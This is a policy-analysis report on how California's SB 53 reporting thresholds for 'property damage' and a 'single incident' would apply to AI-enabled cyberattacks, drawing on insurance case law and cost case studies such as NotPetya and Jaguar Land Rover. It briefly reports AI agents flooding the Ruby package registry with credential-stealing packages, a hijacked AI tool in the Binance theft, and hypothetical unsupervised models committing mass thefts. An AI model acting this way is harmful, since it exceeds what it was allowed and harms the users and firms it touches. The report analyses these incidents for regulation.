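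Copying data probably doesn't count as property damage. In the California Court of Appeal's *Casillas v. Berkshire Hathaway Homestate Insurance Company* (2022), two injured workers alleged that insurers and their investigators had broken into a third company's system almost daily for 15 months and copied about 33,000 litigation files. The plaintiffs conceded that the intruders had not damaged the system, corrupted the files or blocked access to them. The court found no injury to property. It treated the harm as a loss of privacy, which other torts address, and did not decide whether the plaintiffs owned the information.

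If courts apply that view to SB 53, an ordinary data breach would count for almost nothing toward the threshold, however many people it exposes. The costs of notifying customers and settling lawsuits would come from a loss of confidentiality, and the company would still have its files.

Trade secrets are a harder case. Suppose a model copies an unpatented chemical formula worth $1.5 billion and publishes it. The owner still has the formula, but it has lost most of its value. "Deteriorating" seems a fair word for that loss, and the owner has a much better argument than the plaintiffs in *Casillas* had. No ruling on SB 53 settles the question.

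### Repair costs, lost income and customers' losses

Repair costs most clearly count as property damage when an attack has altered or destroyed something, because the cost of repair is a normal measure of damage. The $53,586.83 that the agency in *Ward* spent on its database would qualify. The cost of checking systems that turn out to be unharmed is less clearly property damage. In *Hamidi*, a former Intel employee sent six mass emails to as many as 35,000 company addresses, and Intel's staff spent time trying to block them. The California Supreme Court held that the lost productivity and the blocking effort were not an injury to Intel's computers, which had worked as intended.

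The largest open question is whether property damage includes business interruption, meaning income lost because systems or suppliers were out of action. In *Ward*, lost income made up about 80 percent of the claim. If a $2 billion attack divided in the same way, about $407 million would be restoration and $1.59 billion lost income. The attack would easily pass the threshold if lost income counts and fall far short if it doesn't. *Ward* involved one deleted database, so it doesn't show how losses usually divide, but for many attacks the treatment of lost income could determine whether they reach the threshold.

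The definition's wording favors excluding lost income. It counts damage to property or loss of property, and has no phrase such as "and all resulting losses". Income that a business expected but never earned is not obviously something it owned. Insurance law also distinguishes lost income from property loss. In a case that Guerrero summarizes, a talent agency that lost more than $150 million during the pandemic could not recover, because losing the use of premises to generate income was not in itself a physical loss. The July 2025 draft of SB 53, as a California State Assembly analysis describes it, would have counted damage to "rights in money or property". A lost contractual payment fits "rights in money" better than it fits the enacted wording.

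There is, however, a reasonable argument that property damage includes income lost in an attack. In a case about an airplane, the California Supreme Court treated it as established that the owner of a damaged vehicle can recover for both the damage and the loss of use during repairs. If an attacker encrypts a company's servers, the company could describe its lost income as the value of the use it lost. SB 53 also directs courts to construe it "liberally" to achieve its purposes, and its opening findings list "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" among the possible catastrophic risks, as AGORA's copy shows. A definition of property damage that excluded the main cost of many attacks would serve those purposes badly.

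But the airplane case concerned compensation, and the Civil Code section it relied on covers "all the detriment" that a wrong causes. SB 53 has no similar phrase, so the narrower reading seems somewhat stronger, particularly where the attack did not affect the claimant's own systems. A cautious developer would estimate the loss under both readings.

A similar distinction applies to customers' losses. In the earlier example of a poisoned update to an accounting program, each of the 2,000 companies that installed it has damaged systems, so its repair costs count. A bakery that couldn't place an order with one of those companies has lost only income. According to Justia's summary of *Southern California Gas Leak Co. v. Superior Court of Los Angeles County*, the California Supreme Court refused to let local businesses recover in negligence for income they lost because of a gas leak, since none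 of them alleged injury or property damage. That rule decides who may sue, which is not what SB 53 is about, so the state could argue that the bakery's loss counts too. Still, the case shows how firmly California law separates property damage from purely economic loss.

### Property harm under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets no monetary damage threshold. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report "serious incidents", including those that directly or indirectly lead to "serious harm to property or the environment". The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says that "property" appears to mean physical objects, at least in the definition's original context. Legislators wrote the definition for AI systems with a specific purpose and did not adapt it when they added rules for general-purpose models.

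The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives some idea of how small a serious harm can be. It covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that sort job applicants, not the separate duty on general-purpose models. Under the guidance, damage is serious if it leaves property unfit for its intended purpose, and it should in any case exceed 5 percent of the purchase price, or €2,000 for a machine that cost €40,000. The guidance also mentions cultural significance, the effect on people's livelihoods, how permanent the damage is, and its ripple effects.

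Each approach can therefore miss harm that the other covers. A model that ruined one factory robot could trigger a report under the European wording, but the damage would be far below California's $1 billion threshold. If a model wiped $2 billion worth of databases, the loss would probably pass California's threshold but, on the physical reading, would not count as harm to "property" in Europe.

The Commission has tried to close that gap. Its guidelines for general-purpose models treat a "serious cybersecurity breach" as a serious incident, and so does the code of practice that providers can sign. Neither document binds a court, as the Institute for Law & AI points out. The Commission's reporting template sets deadlines of 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days for serious harm to property, according to Act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. OpenAI reported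 the Hugging Face attack to the EU's AI Office, but it did not report an episode in May 2026 in which its agents flooded the registry for the Ruby programming language with hundreds of software packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials.

European law leaves "incident" undefined too. The Commission's draft quotes the definition of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which covers an "event, circumstance or series of events" and so plainly includes harm spread over several events. But Tech Policy Press' *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* objects that the draft itself concentrates on single occurrences and neglects the cumulative effects of many AI systems interacting. European regulators do not have to add losses up to a fixed sum, so counting matters less there than in California, where it can decide whether losses reach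 the threshold.

### How courts count occurrences

The law on whether many losses are one event is best developed in insurance disputes. Policies often set a limit, the most the insurer will pay for each occurrence, and a deductible, the amount the policyholder must bear for each occurrence. Suppose a company suffers 100 thefts of $50,000 under a policy with a $100,000 deductible. The company recovers nothing if each theft is a separate occurrence, but $4.9 million if all of them are one. SB 53's single-incident test works much like a $1 billion deductible, because smaller losses can meet it only if they are counted together as one incident.

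Most American courts apply some form of the cause test, under which losses that share a cause are one occurrence. California's courts have sometimes applied it broadly. *EOTT Energy Corp. v. Storebrand International Insurance Co.* (1996) concerned more than 650 thefts of diesel fuel, which the owner attributed to one organized scheme. A state appeals court held that the thefts could be a single occurrence if they had the same or a related cause. In *Chemstar v. Liberty Mutual* (1994), a federal appeals court applying California law treated plaster damage in 28 homes as one occurrence because it all resulted from a manufacturer's failure to warn.

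A cause test can be difficult to apply because the court must choose which cause to count. In *Nicor v. Associated Electric & Gas* (2006), the Illinois Supreme Court also applied a cause test to mercury spills in almost 200 homes, which occurred as workers removed old gas equipment. It found a separate occurrence in each home because each spill came from a separate human act and no common defect linked them.

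An effect test counts injuries instead. In 1891 the English Court of Appeal decided that when a tram overturned and hurt about 40 passengers, the tramway company had suffered a separate accident for each injured person. Few courts would count that way today without clear wording, and SB 53 gives little support for it. The act refers to damage "arising from" an incident that involves a model's conduct, which treats the damage as a result of the incident, so one incident can have any number of victims.

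English courts now usually decide whether losses count as one event by looking for "unities" of time, place, cause and intent. The approach goes back to an arbitration over four airliners hijacked in September 1970. The arbitrator treated the destruction of three of them, which the hijackers blew up together at Dawson's Field in Jordan, as one event. The fourth, blown up in Cairo days earlier, was a separate event, even though it was part of the same campaign. In *Kuwait Airways v. Kuwait Insurance* (1996), a judge used the same factors and treated the loss of 15 aircraft that Iraqi forces captured at Kuwait's airport as one occurrence. The test has no formula for weighing the factors, so it is flexible and its results are hard to predict.

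### One occurrence or two at the World Trade Center

The best-known dispute of this kind followed the attacks of September 11, 2001. Companies controlled by the developer Larry Silverstein had leased the World Trade Center that July and arranged property insurance of about $3.5 billion per occurrence from about two dozen insurers. The insurers owed up to that amount if the two plane strikes counted as one occurrence, and up to about $7.1 billion if they counted as two.

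Most of the insurers had not yet issued final policies, so the courts had to decide which draft wording governed each one. One form, circulated by Silverstein's broker, defined an occurrence as all losses "attributable directly or indirectly to one cause or to one series of similar causes". In 2003 the federal appeals court in New York ruled that no reasonable jury could find the attacks to be more than one occurrence under that definition. Another form, from the insurer Travelers, didn't define "occurrence". The court thought the term ambiguous and left the question to a jury, which in December 2004 found two occurrences for the nine insurers under that form.

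The attacks on the towers therefore counted as one occurrence for some insurers and two for others, and Silverstein's companies could collect at most about $4.6 billion. In *Aioi Nissay Dowa v. Heraldglen* (2013), the English High Court upheld arbitrators who had applied the unities and found two events. The attackers had followed a single plot, but different teams had hijacked different planes and struck different towers.

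SB 53's wording resembles the Travelers form because it does not define "incident" and so leaves room for argument about the facts. The broker's wording, "series of similar causes", is closer to the phrase "scheme, or course of conduct" that California's legislators removed.

The towers are a poor model for dispersed losses in one respect, because each was worth far more than $1 billion and either attack alone would have exceeded SB 53's threshold. The number of incidents matters only when each separate loss is below the threshold, as in the example of 40,000 thefts of $30,000. If one instruction started all those thefts, *EOTT* is the state's best precedent. Under the English approach, a year of break-ins at different firms has a common intent but little unity of time or place.

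Contract cases are only a loose guide to interpreting a statute. A court reading an insurance policy looks for what the two parties intended and, if the words remain ambiguous, generally favors the policyholder. The court in *Ward* refused to consider public policy at all. SB 53 has no parties, and a court has to consider its purpose, which could favor a broad reading of "incident". But courts hesitate to impose penalties under wording that gave no fair warning, and a developer facing a fine for an unreported incident would argue that the statute gave none.

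State precedent could also affect how incidents are counted. New York's highest court has long asked how close losses were in time and place and whether one chain of causes connected them. In a 1959 case, it counted two accidents when heavy rain brought down the walls of two neighboring buildings less than an hour apart. A New York judge who started from that precedent might split an AI-enabled crime wave into more incidents than a California judge would, although the two states' laws use the same words.

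### One PHP flaw and many attackers

These tests are hardest to apply to software flaws, because one mistake in widely used code can expose millions of machines to attackers who have no connection to each other. A hypothetical example is a flaw in PHP, a programming language that a large share of the world's websites use.

Suppose 500 unrelated groups each used an unsupervised model to exploit the same critical flaw in PHP, and each caused $4 million of damage, for a total of $2 billion. The table compares this case with the two earlier examples.

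| | Poisoned update, 2,000 firms | One unsupervised model, 40,000 thefts in a year | PHP flaw, 500 unrelated groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause test | One incident | One if the cause is the original instruction, 40,000 if it is each break-in | Probably 500 |
| Effect test | 2,000 | 40,000 | One for each victim, so at least 500 |
| Unities of time, place, cause and intent | Probably one | Probably many | At least 500 |

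The attacks are closer to *Nicor* than to *Chemstar*, because 500 groups each decided separately to attack. The state's best argument for a single incident would be that all the damage came from the same faulty code, as the plaster damage in *Chemstar* came from one missing warning. But SB 53 also requires the incident to involve a frontier model doing one of the listed things, such as carrying out a cyberattack, and a flaw in PHP is not something a model does. If all 500 groups had used the same company's model, the state might argue that the model's release was the common cause, but releasing a model isn't on the list either.

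The largest loss that counted would then be $4 million, or 0.4 percent of the threshold. If a single group instead attacked thousands of sites in one automated campaign, the attacks would share a cause and an intent. Even the English approach might well treat them as one incident if they all happened within a day or two. Two waves of attacks could therefore exploit the same flaw and do the same damage to the same websites, but only the wave launched by a single group would pass the threshold.

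Losses from precautions would add little in either case. A website owner who closes the site for a day for fear of an attack loses visitors and perhaps income, but no property has been damaged and no model has attacked the site.

### No ruling on the phrase so far

No court or regulator appears to have interpreted "single incident" in a frontier AI law yet. California considered the Hugging Face attack not reportable because it had not caused enough harm, so the state did not need to count incidents. Its November lawsuit against OpenAI relies on laws that do not contain the phrase. New York's act is not yet in force.

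Legislators may change the reporting rule before a judge has to interpret it. Executive Order N-9-26 directs a California agency to recommend a new definition of critical safety incidents. The Institute for Law & AI, which considers the present thresholds "too high or too uncertain", wants the definition to list observable events, such as an autonomous cyberattack by a model, whether or not harm results. Developers would then not need to add up losses before reporting an attack, but the $1 billion threshold and the single-incident requirement would remain in the definition of catastrophic risk unless legislators changed that too.

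For now, developers have to interpret the phrase themselves. A developer that reports a billion-dollar loss will have to explain on the state's reporting form why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident. These reports are exempt from California's public records law, but the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymized, aggregated information from them every year starting January 1, 2027. That information may or may not show how companies have been counting.

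## Case studies of the costliest cyber events

Deciding whether a cyberattack did more than $1 billion of damage requires a total that nobody records. Leiserson (2025), in *A Category Three Cyber Hurricane*, says independent assessments of what cyber incidents cost are nearly non-existent, because the victims and the firms that help them recover hold most of the data and have little reason to share it.

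The published totals for large events are reconstructions, and some are much more reliable than others. No frontier model is known to have carried out any of the six events below, but they are the best evidence on how a billion-dollar cyber loss builds up and how soon anyone can tell that it has passed a threshold.

### How estimators reconstruct a loss

Estimates of a cyber event's cost usually start with company filings, since listed companies have to tell investors about events that significantly affect their results. Accountants have checked the figures, but each company chooses what to include, so one reports lost sales, another lost profit, and a third only the bills for consultants and new computers.

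Lost sales overstate the damage. If a factory normally sells $10 million of goods a week and saves $7 million on parts and energy while it is shut, it loses $3 million a week, the sum of its lost profit and the fixed costs, such as rent, that it still has to pay. Some sales are also delayed rather than lost. When malware disrupted the German skincare company Beiersdorf in 2017, €35 million of its sales moved from one quarter to the next.

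Insurance claims are more detailed because the insurer has a reason to challenge every item. But they include only losses the policy covers, and a disputed claim can take years to settle.

When estimators can't wait for either source, they model the lost output. They multiply the value of a week's normal production by the number of weeks lost, and make an assumption about how quickly production recovers. This can give a figure within weeks, but the recovery assumption may affect it as much as anything already known about the attack.

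Losses at suppliers and customers are the hardest to count. Adding up lost sales along a supply chain counts the same goods more than once, because the price of a car already includes the price of its seats. Counting only profit and fixed costs at each firm avoids this double counting, but few small suppliers publish either figure.

### How NotPetya spread and what it cost

NotPetya is the usual example of a cyberattack that cost billions. Russian military intelligence released the malware on June 27, 2017, to cripple Ukrainian organizations. It got in through a back door that the attackers had planted in M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many Ukrainian firms used for tax reporting (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020, *Pirates without Borders*).

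Once inside a network, NotPetya spread without human help by combining two tools. EternalBlue, an American intelligence tool that a hacking group had leaked that April, broke into Windows computers that lacked a recent security patch. Mimikatz pulled administrators' passwords out of an infected computer's memory. NotPetya then used those passwords to log in to computers that had the patch, so one unpatched computer could expose an otherwise patched network.

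The malware scrambled the index that a computer uses to find its files and displayed a ransom demand. Paying was useless because the attackers had not kept track of the decryption keys. The malware infected multinational companies through their Ukrainian subsidiaries and spread to their offices and factories around the world.

Crosignani and colleagues searched regulatory filings and more than 4,500 newspaper articles for victims. They found eight listed companies that had published their costs and for which supply-chain data existed.

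| Company | Reported cost | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Merck | $670 million | Manufacturing, research and sales stopped, and some vaccine orders went unfilled |
| FedEx | $400 million | Its European subsidiary, TNT Express, could not process orders normally |
| Maersk | $300 million | Shipping operations and port terminals lost their computer systems |
| Mondelez | $180 million | The food company's global logistics broke down |
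| Reckitt Benckiser | $117 million | Production, shipping and invoicing stopped at several sites |
| Nuance | $92 million | Hospitals lost its cloud-based dictation service |
| Beiersdorf | $43 million | Sites lost email for days |
| WPP | $15 million | The advertising group's systems were not fully connected, which limited the damage |

The total is about $1.8 billion. Most of these sums mix repair costs with lost income. Maersk's $300 million, for example, includes lost revenue as well as the cost of reinstalling 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days. Maersk's volume fell by only 20 percent in that time because staff handled the rest by hand. FedEx customers still faced delays and invoicing problems six weeks after the attack.

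Two of the eight companies reported restoration costs separately from their other losses. Mondelez spent $84 million on forensic work and restoring its networks, or 47 percent of its total loss, and Nuance spent $24 million on restoration, or 26 percent. If those shares applied to all eight companies, restoration would have cost between roughly $470 million and $850 million. This estimate relies on only two companies, but it suggests that restoration could have cost the eight less than $1 billion, even though their total loss was well above that.

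The figure for Merck's loss also varies by source, from well below $1 billion to well above it. The $670 million covers 2017. In its insurance dispute, the company put its losses at about $1.4 billion, presumably because the claim covered a longer period and more kinds of loss. Its insurers refused to pay, arguing that their policies excluded acts of war. A New Jersey appeals court rejected that argument in *Merck v. ACE American Insurance* in 2023, and the parties settled in January 2024, six and a half years after the attack.

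### Where the $10 billion figure came from

Most accounts put the damage from NotPetya at $10 billion. That figure comes from Andy Greenberg's August 2018 *Wired* article, *The Untold Story of NotPetya*. Greenberg attributed it to a White House assessment, which Tom Bossert, President Trump's homeland security adviser at the time of the attack, confirmed to him. In February 2018, the White House had said publicly only that the damage ran to billions of dollars.

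The government does not appear to have published how it calculated the $10 billion, so nobody outside the government can check it. It is unclear whether this round number includes customers' losses, sales that were delayed rather than lost, or the cost to Ukraine's government and small businesses.

The eight companies' reports account for less than a fifth of the figure. The figure could still be right, because the list leaves out every firm in Ukraine and Russia, as well as private companies, hospitals and government agencies. It also omits some large victims, such as the French building materials company Saint-Gobain, for lack of supply-chain data. For the figure to hold, the missing victims' losses and any indirect losses would have to total more than $8 billion.

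NotPetya's total losses clearly exceeded $1 billion if lost income counts, since Merck and FedEx alone reported $1.07 billion between them. All the losses came from one release of one piece of malware, so NotPetya is a single incident under almost any test except one that counts each victim separately.

### What NotPetya cost its victims' customers

Crosignani and colleagues, economists at the Federal Reserve, studied how much damage spread to companies that the malware had not infected. They used a commercial database of almost a million supplier and customer relationships and found 233 customers and 320 suppliers of the eight victims. They matched these firms to accounts for 15,781 companies worldwide, covering 2014 to 2018.

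The study compares each customer of a victim with firms of similar size in the same industry and country that did not buy from one. In one example, two American medical equipment makers use different shipping companies, Maersk and Evergreen Marine. Maersk happened to have an infected Ukrainian subsidiary and Evergreen did not, so the difference in how the two manufacturers fared afterwards is plausibly due to NotPetya.

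The economists measured profit before interest and taxes as a share of assets. The estimated effect is the change in that share among customers minus the change among the comparison firms. If the share fell from 6 percent to 5 percent among customers and rose from 6 percent to 6.3 percent among the comparison firms, the effect would be a drop of 1.3 percentage points.

The study found a drop of 1.3 points, about a quarter of the median sample firm's profitability. Four other versions of the comparison gave drops of between 1.0 and 1.5 points, and the two groups had followed similar trends before the attack. The harm was concentrated among customers with few alternatives. Those with one to four suppliers in the victim's industry lost 2.9 points, while those with five or more had no measurable loss. The study found no significant effect on the victims' suppliers or on the customers' own customers,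 so the losses seem to have spread no further than the victims' direct customers.

From this, they estimated that customers lost $7.3 billion, four times what the eight victims reported. They call the estimate conservative, but the dollar figure is much less certain than the finding that customers were harmed. According to a footnote, the estimate combines the 1.3-point drop with the number, average profitability and average assets of customers in four size groups. Multiplying the published averages gives about $560 billion of profit a year, and 1.3 percent of that is $7.3 billion.

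The drop, however, was 1.3 percent of *assets*. The same customers had about $9.1 trillion in assets, so applying the drop to that total would give a loss of some $118 billion a year, which is hard to believe for outages that lasted a few weeks. The figure is probably too high because the comparison gives every firm equal weight, while the largest quarter of customers owned about 80 percent of the assets. A drop typical of smaller customers cannot safely be applied to the largest ones. Even if the $7.3 billion method is right, the margin of error on the 1.3 points gives a range of about $0.7 billion to $14 billion.

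The customers' losses of $7.3 billion and the victims' $1.8 billion add up to $9.1 billion, which is close to the White House figure. This does not confirm that figure, because the two estimates cover different firms and the agreement may well be a coincidence. The study is good evidence that customers' losses can be large compared with those of the firms an attack hits directly, but it does not justify multiplying the cost of other attacks by four.

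### The Cyber Monitoring Centre and Jaguar Land Rover

Britain now has a non-profit, the Cyber Monitoring Centre, whose job is to produce such totals quickly. The insurance industry set it up, and Ciaran Martin, the first head of the country's National Cyber Security Centre, leads its technical committee. It rates events on a five-point scale by their cost and the number of British organizations they affect. The scale starts at £100 million, and its top category covers losses above £5 billion, according to SCL's *Cybersecurity Monitoring Centre*.

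An assessment has four stages: initial review, data collection, modelling and categorization. WiredGov reported that the Centre aims to finish within 30 days of detecting an event, though the Centre warned that assessments might take longer in its first year.

Its largest case so far is the attack on Jaguar Land Rover (JLR), a carmaker that normally builds around 1,000 cars a day in Britain. On September 2, 2025, JLR announced that it had shut down its own systems to limit the damage (*Statement on Cyber Incident*, 2025). Its main British factories then stopped production for about five weeks.

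On October 22, the Cyber Monitoring Centre (2025) estimated that the Jaguar cyberattack cost Britain £1.9 billion, with a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion, and affected more than 5,000 organizations. The central estimate was about $2.5 billion, according to Hallam (2025) in *Jaguar cyberattack the UK's most expensive to date*.

In the Centre's model, each week of shutdown reduced output at JLR's British factories by nearly 5,000 vehicles and cost £108 million in lost profit and fixed costs, so five weeks cost about £540 million. The Centre then assumed that production would recover in a straight line from October 8 to early January. If output started from close to zero, the recovery period would cost roughly another £675 million, more than the shutdown itself. The model also includes three months of production at 120 percent of the normal rate, which recovers a little of the loss.

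The Centre also counted the cost of investigating the attack and rebuilding JLR's computer systems, and the losses at dealers and several tiers of suppliers. JLR has almost 1,000 direct suppliers and thousands of indirect ones. The Centre calculated their losses from the same production assumptions and assumed that the key suppliers would stay solvent. It left out JLR's foreign operations and all foreign suppliers and dealers, so the worldwide loss was probably higher.

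The Centre describes the estimate as a scenario and says some of its information was anecdotal. Retail Systems' *Jaguar Land Rover outage estimated as 'most damaging cyber event'* reports that other analysts had put the loss during the shutdown at around £50 million a week. That is less than half the Centre's weekly figure for JLR alone, though the two figures may not measure the same thing.

For the quarter that ended in September 2025, JLR reported £196 million (about $260 million) in exceptional costs from the attack, around a tenth of the Centre's total. Some of that presumably went on advice and investigation, so property damage was probably an even smaller share. Almost everything else in the total was income that JLR and other firms lost, partly because JLR chose to switch off its systems. If courts exclude business interruption from property damage, the costliest cyberattack in British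 history might fall far short of California's $1 billion threshold.

NotPetya infected many companies, whereas the JLR attack had one primary victim, and the other 5,000 organizations lost money because they did business with JLR. A developer could argue that the attack damaged none of their property.

### Why Marks & Spencer and Co-op counted as one event

For its first published assessment, the Centre had to decide how many incidents there were. In April 2025, hackers attacked the British retailers Marks & Spencer (M&S) and Co-op within days of each other. M&S stopped selling online, and Co-op switched off some of its systems.

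The Centre treated the two attacks as a single combined event. Infosecurity Magazine's *M&S and Co-op Hacks Classified as Single Cyber Event* gives its three reasons:

- one group of attackers was probably responsible for both;
- both retailers disclosed their attacks in late April;
- the attackers used similar tactics and techniques.

The luxury store Harrods reported an attack at about the same time, and the same group claimed responsibility. The Centre still left Harrods out because it knew too little about the attack's cause and effects.

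The first two reasons resemble the unities of intent and time that English courts look for in insurance disputes. The Centre did not require unity of place or a shared technical failure, so its test is somewhat looser. On the same reasoning, if one criminal group attacked 50 companies in a month by the same method, the attacks might count as one event. A year-long campaign would be harder to group because the attacks would be less close in time. The Harrods decision also suggests that, in practice, an estimator can add losses together only if it has enough information to connect them.

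The attacks on M&S and Co-op together cost between £270 million and £440 million, according to Computer Weekly's *M&S, Co-op attacks a 'Category 2 cyber hurricane', say UK experts*. The Centre used card-spending data, which showed that daily spending fell by 22 percent at M&S and 11 percent at Co-op during the first 30 days. Its estimate included lost sales, recovery work and legal costs but no ransom, since nobody outside the companies knew whether they had paid one. The Centre lowered the estimate when M&S restarted some online sales earlier than planned.

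TechRadar's *M&S and Co-op hacks publicly defined as a single attack* (2025) reported an estimated range of $363 million to $592 million for the combined losses. M&S alone expected to lose about £300 million, or some $400 million. Grouping the two attacks could therefore have mattered under a $500 million threshold like SB 1047's, because M&S's loss is below it but the top of the combined range is above it. The losses are well below $1 billion whether the attacks are counted separately or together.

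Co-op's later figures make it easy to get such a total wrong by mixing lost revenue with lost profit. Computer Weekly's *Jaguar Land Rover attack to cost UK £1.9bn, say cyber monitors* lists £206 million in costs for Co-op in its timeline. Co-op's half-year results describe that sum as lost revenue and put the lost profit at about £80 million. M&S's £300 million was an estimate of lost profit, so the comparable total is about £380 million, which falls inside the Centre's range. Using the £206 million instead would give £506 million, well above the range.

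In October 2026, a cyberattack switched off refrigerators in 250 to 300 French supermarkets, and Paris prosecutors indicated that it had started fires, according to Digital Journal's *French supermarket chains say cyberattack forced refrigerator shutdown* (2026). Spoiled food and burned buildings are plainly property damage, so an attack with a much smaller total loss could have a larger share that counts under SB 53.

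### Change Healthcare and delayed payments

Change Healthcare, a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth Group, passes bills and payments between health insurers, hospitals, doctors and pharmacies. In February 2024 a ransomware gang broke in through a remote-access portal that lacked multi-factor authentication, copied data on about 190 million people and encrypted the company's systems. UnitedHealth disclosed the attack on February 21, disconnected the systems and paid a $22 million ransom.

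UnitedHealth's estimates of its own loss rose throughout 2024. In April it expected the attack to cost between $1.35 billion and $1.6 billion that year. By July it expected at least $2.3 billion, and in its annual results it reported a final figure of about $3.1 billion. The first estimate, made 55 days after disclosure, was about 44% to 52% of the final figure, but it already exceeded $1 billion.

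The annual total consists of about $2.2 billion in direct response costs and almost $900 million in lost business. The response costs include rebuilding the payment platform, which looks like property damage, but also extra medical bills that UnitedHealth paid because it had suspended some of its usual checks on treatment. The company did not give a split that matches the wording of SB 53, so the property share could plausibly be above or below $1 billion.

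None of this includes most of the harm to hospitals and doctors. In an American Hospital Association survey of nearly 1,000 hospitals, 94 percent reported some financial effect. Many providers could not bill insurers for weeks. UnitedHealth lent them around $9 billion without interest, and the federal Medicare agency also paid some doctors early, as Leiserson notes.

That $9 billion measures delayed cash, so adding it to the $3.1 billion would badly overstate the loss. If a hospital receives $100 million 60 days late and has to borrow that amount at 8 percent a year while it waits, the delay costs it about $1.3 million. The hospital loses the full amount only on bills it can never collect. Nobody seems to have published a reliable total for interest, uncollected bills and extra staff time across the health system, so the loss to everyone other than UnitedHealth remains largely unknown.

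### CrowdStrike's faulty update

The CrowdStrike outage of July 19, 2024, was an accident, but it shows how fast one mistake in widely used software can spread. CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows. That morning it sent customers a routine update to the rules the software uses to recognize attacks. The new rules used 21 inputs, but the software supplied only 20. When it tried to read the 21st, it read memory it should not have, and Windows crashed.

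CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then about 8.5 million computers had crashed, according to Microsoft, and many could not stay on long enough to download a fix. Technicians had to restart them in a special mode and delete the faulty file, often by hand. Airlines cancelled flights, hospitals postponed treatment and some banks lost services.

Five days later Parametrix, a company that insures against cloud outages, estimated that the outage had cost the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion. It could produce the estimate quickly because it already had data on which companies depended on which technology, and could combine this with typical losses for each industry. The figure is therefore modeled rather than added up from reported losses, and it leaves out smaller firms and most of the world.

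Actual losses varied widely between similar companies. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and estimated its loss at $500 million, while some competitors recovered within a day or two. A model based on a typical airline would have missed much of that difference.

Computer Weekly quotes the Cyber Monitoring Centre as calling the outage "shallow and broad", in contrast to the "narrow and deep" attacks on M&S and Co-op. Shallow damage is hard to classify as property loss because the computers were unusable for hours or days, but their data mostly survived. No one has published a reliable average for repair labor per computer, but if that labor counts as property loss, an average of $59 would put the total above $500 million, and $118 would put it above $1 billion.

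### The theft from Binance

The loss from the theft at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance is far easier to estimate. Hackers took about $6.3 billion in late October 2026, and the FBI blamed TraderTraitor, its name for a group of North Korean hackers, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026).

Stolen cryptocurrency is easy to count because most transfers appear on a public ledger. When hackers took about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, the FBI published the amount and named the culprit five days later. The main uncertainty is the price of the coins. If coins worth $6.3 billion on the day of a theft lose a third of their value over the next month, they are worth $4.2 billion at the end of it. Under California's usual measure of theft, the loss would be $6.3 billion, if courts apply that measure to SB 53.

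Nearly all of the Binance loss is property loss, and it is six times California's threshold. The theft still probably falls outside the definition of catastrophic risk, because people appear to have directed it. Binance's investigation described months of preparation by people, including sham job interviews, followed by the hijacking of an AI tool that belonged to Binance. The security executive Ori Segal argued in the Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026) that the tool was the only new element and that the hackers needed no AI for the other steps.

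### Which events pass the thresholds, and how soon anyone could tell

The table below counts losses in two ways. The narrow count includes only stolen money, ransom and the repair of damaged systems or data. The wide count adds lost income and the losses of suppliers and customers. A "usable" estimate is the first public figure good enough to show whether the wide count was above or below $1 billion. Sterling estimates are converted to dollars at 2025 exchange rates.

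| Event | Low and high estimate | Share that is clearly property loss | Victims | Time until a usable estimate | Above $500 million? (narrow / wide) | Above $1 billion? (narrow / wide) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, 2017 | $1.8 billion (eight companies) to $10 billion | Perhaps a quarter to a half | Eight large listed companies and many others | About 4 months | Probably / yes | Unclear / yes |
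| Change Healthcare, 2024 | $1.35 billion (first forecast) to $3.1 billion, for UnitedHealth alone | Unclear, at most about 70 percent | One company directly, most American hospitals indirectly | 55 days | Probably / yes | Unclear / yes |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | $5.4 billion for large American companies, no reliable world total | Unclear, mostly repair labor | Owners of 8.5 million computers | 5 days | Unclear / yes | Unclear / yes |
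| M&S and Co-op, 2025 | $363 million to $592 million | Probably a minority | Two retailers directly, their suppliers indirectly | 59 days | No / only near the top of the range | No / no |
| Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | $2.1 billion to $2.8 billion, Britain only | About a tenth or less | One company directly, more than 5,000 organizations indirectly | 50 days | Probably not / yes | Probably not / yes |
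| Binance, 2026 | About $6.3 billion | Nearly all | One exchange, possibly its customers | A few weeks at most | Yes / yes | Yes / yes |

Five of the six events pass $1 billion on the wide count, but only the Binance theft clearly does on the narrow one. Apart from the two retail attacks, each event began with one intrusion, one release of malware or one faulty update, so its losses can plausibly be counted together. When losses spread from a single starting point, whether they pass the threshold is likely to depend more often on the meaning of "property" than on the meaning of "single incident".

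If the reporting clock had started with the attack, most of the estimates would have arrived long after the deadline. Three took between 50 and 59 days, more than three times California's 15-day limit and at least 16 times New York's 72-hour limit. The Cyber Monitoring Centre missed its 30-day target in both of its cases, and that target is already twice California's limit. The United States has no equivalent body, so a developer there might have to wait for the victims' quarterly results. Merck did not disclose its NotPetya losses until October 26, 2017, 121 days after the attack.

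If California's 15-day reporting period starts only once the developer knows that losses have passed $1 billion, the state will learn of incidents late. A developer whose model had caused the JLR shutdown could have waited for the Centre's estimate on day 50 and then reported as late as day 65, about four weeks after JLR's factories started running again.

Under New York's "reasonable belief" standard, a rough weekly figure might be enough to start the reporting deadline. A complete shutdown of JLR's British factories would have cost $1 billion after seven weeks at the Centre's estimate of £108 million (about $142 million) a week, and sooner with suppliers included. At the other analysts' £50 million a week, it would have taken 15 weeks. One developer could therefore reasonably believe that losses from the shutdown had reached $1 billion two months before another developer who relied on a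 different but respectable estimate.

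## Crime reports, surveys and national estimates of small losses

Totals for dispersed losses come from victims' complaints, payment records, and surveys that question a sample of people and scale up their answers. Nobody reconstructs a $20,000 theft the way the Cyber Monitoring Centre reconstructed the Jaguar Land Rover shutdown. Small crimes clearly cost far more than $1 billion a year in total, but how much more is very uncertain.

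### What victims reported to the FBI in 2025

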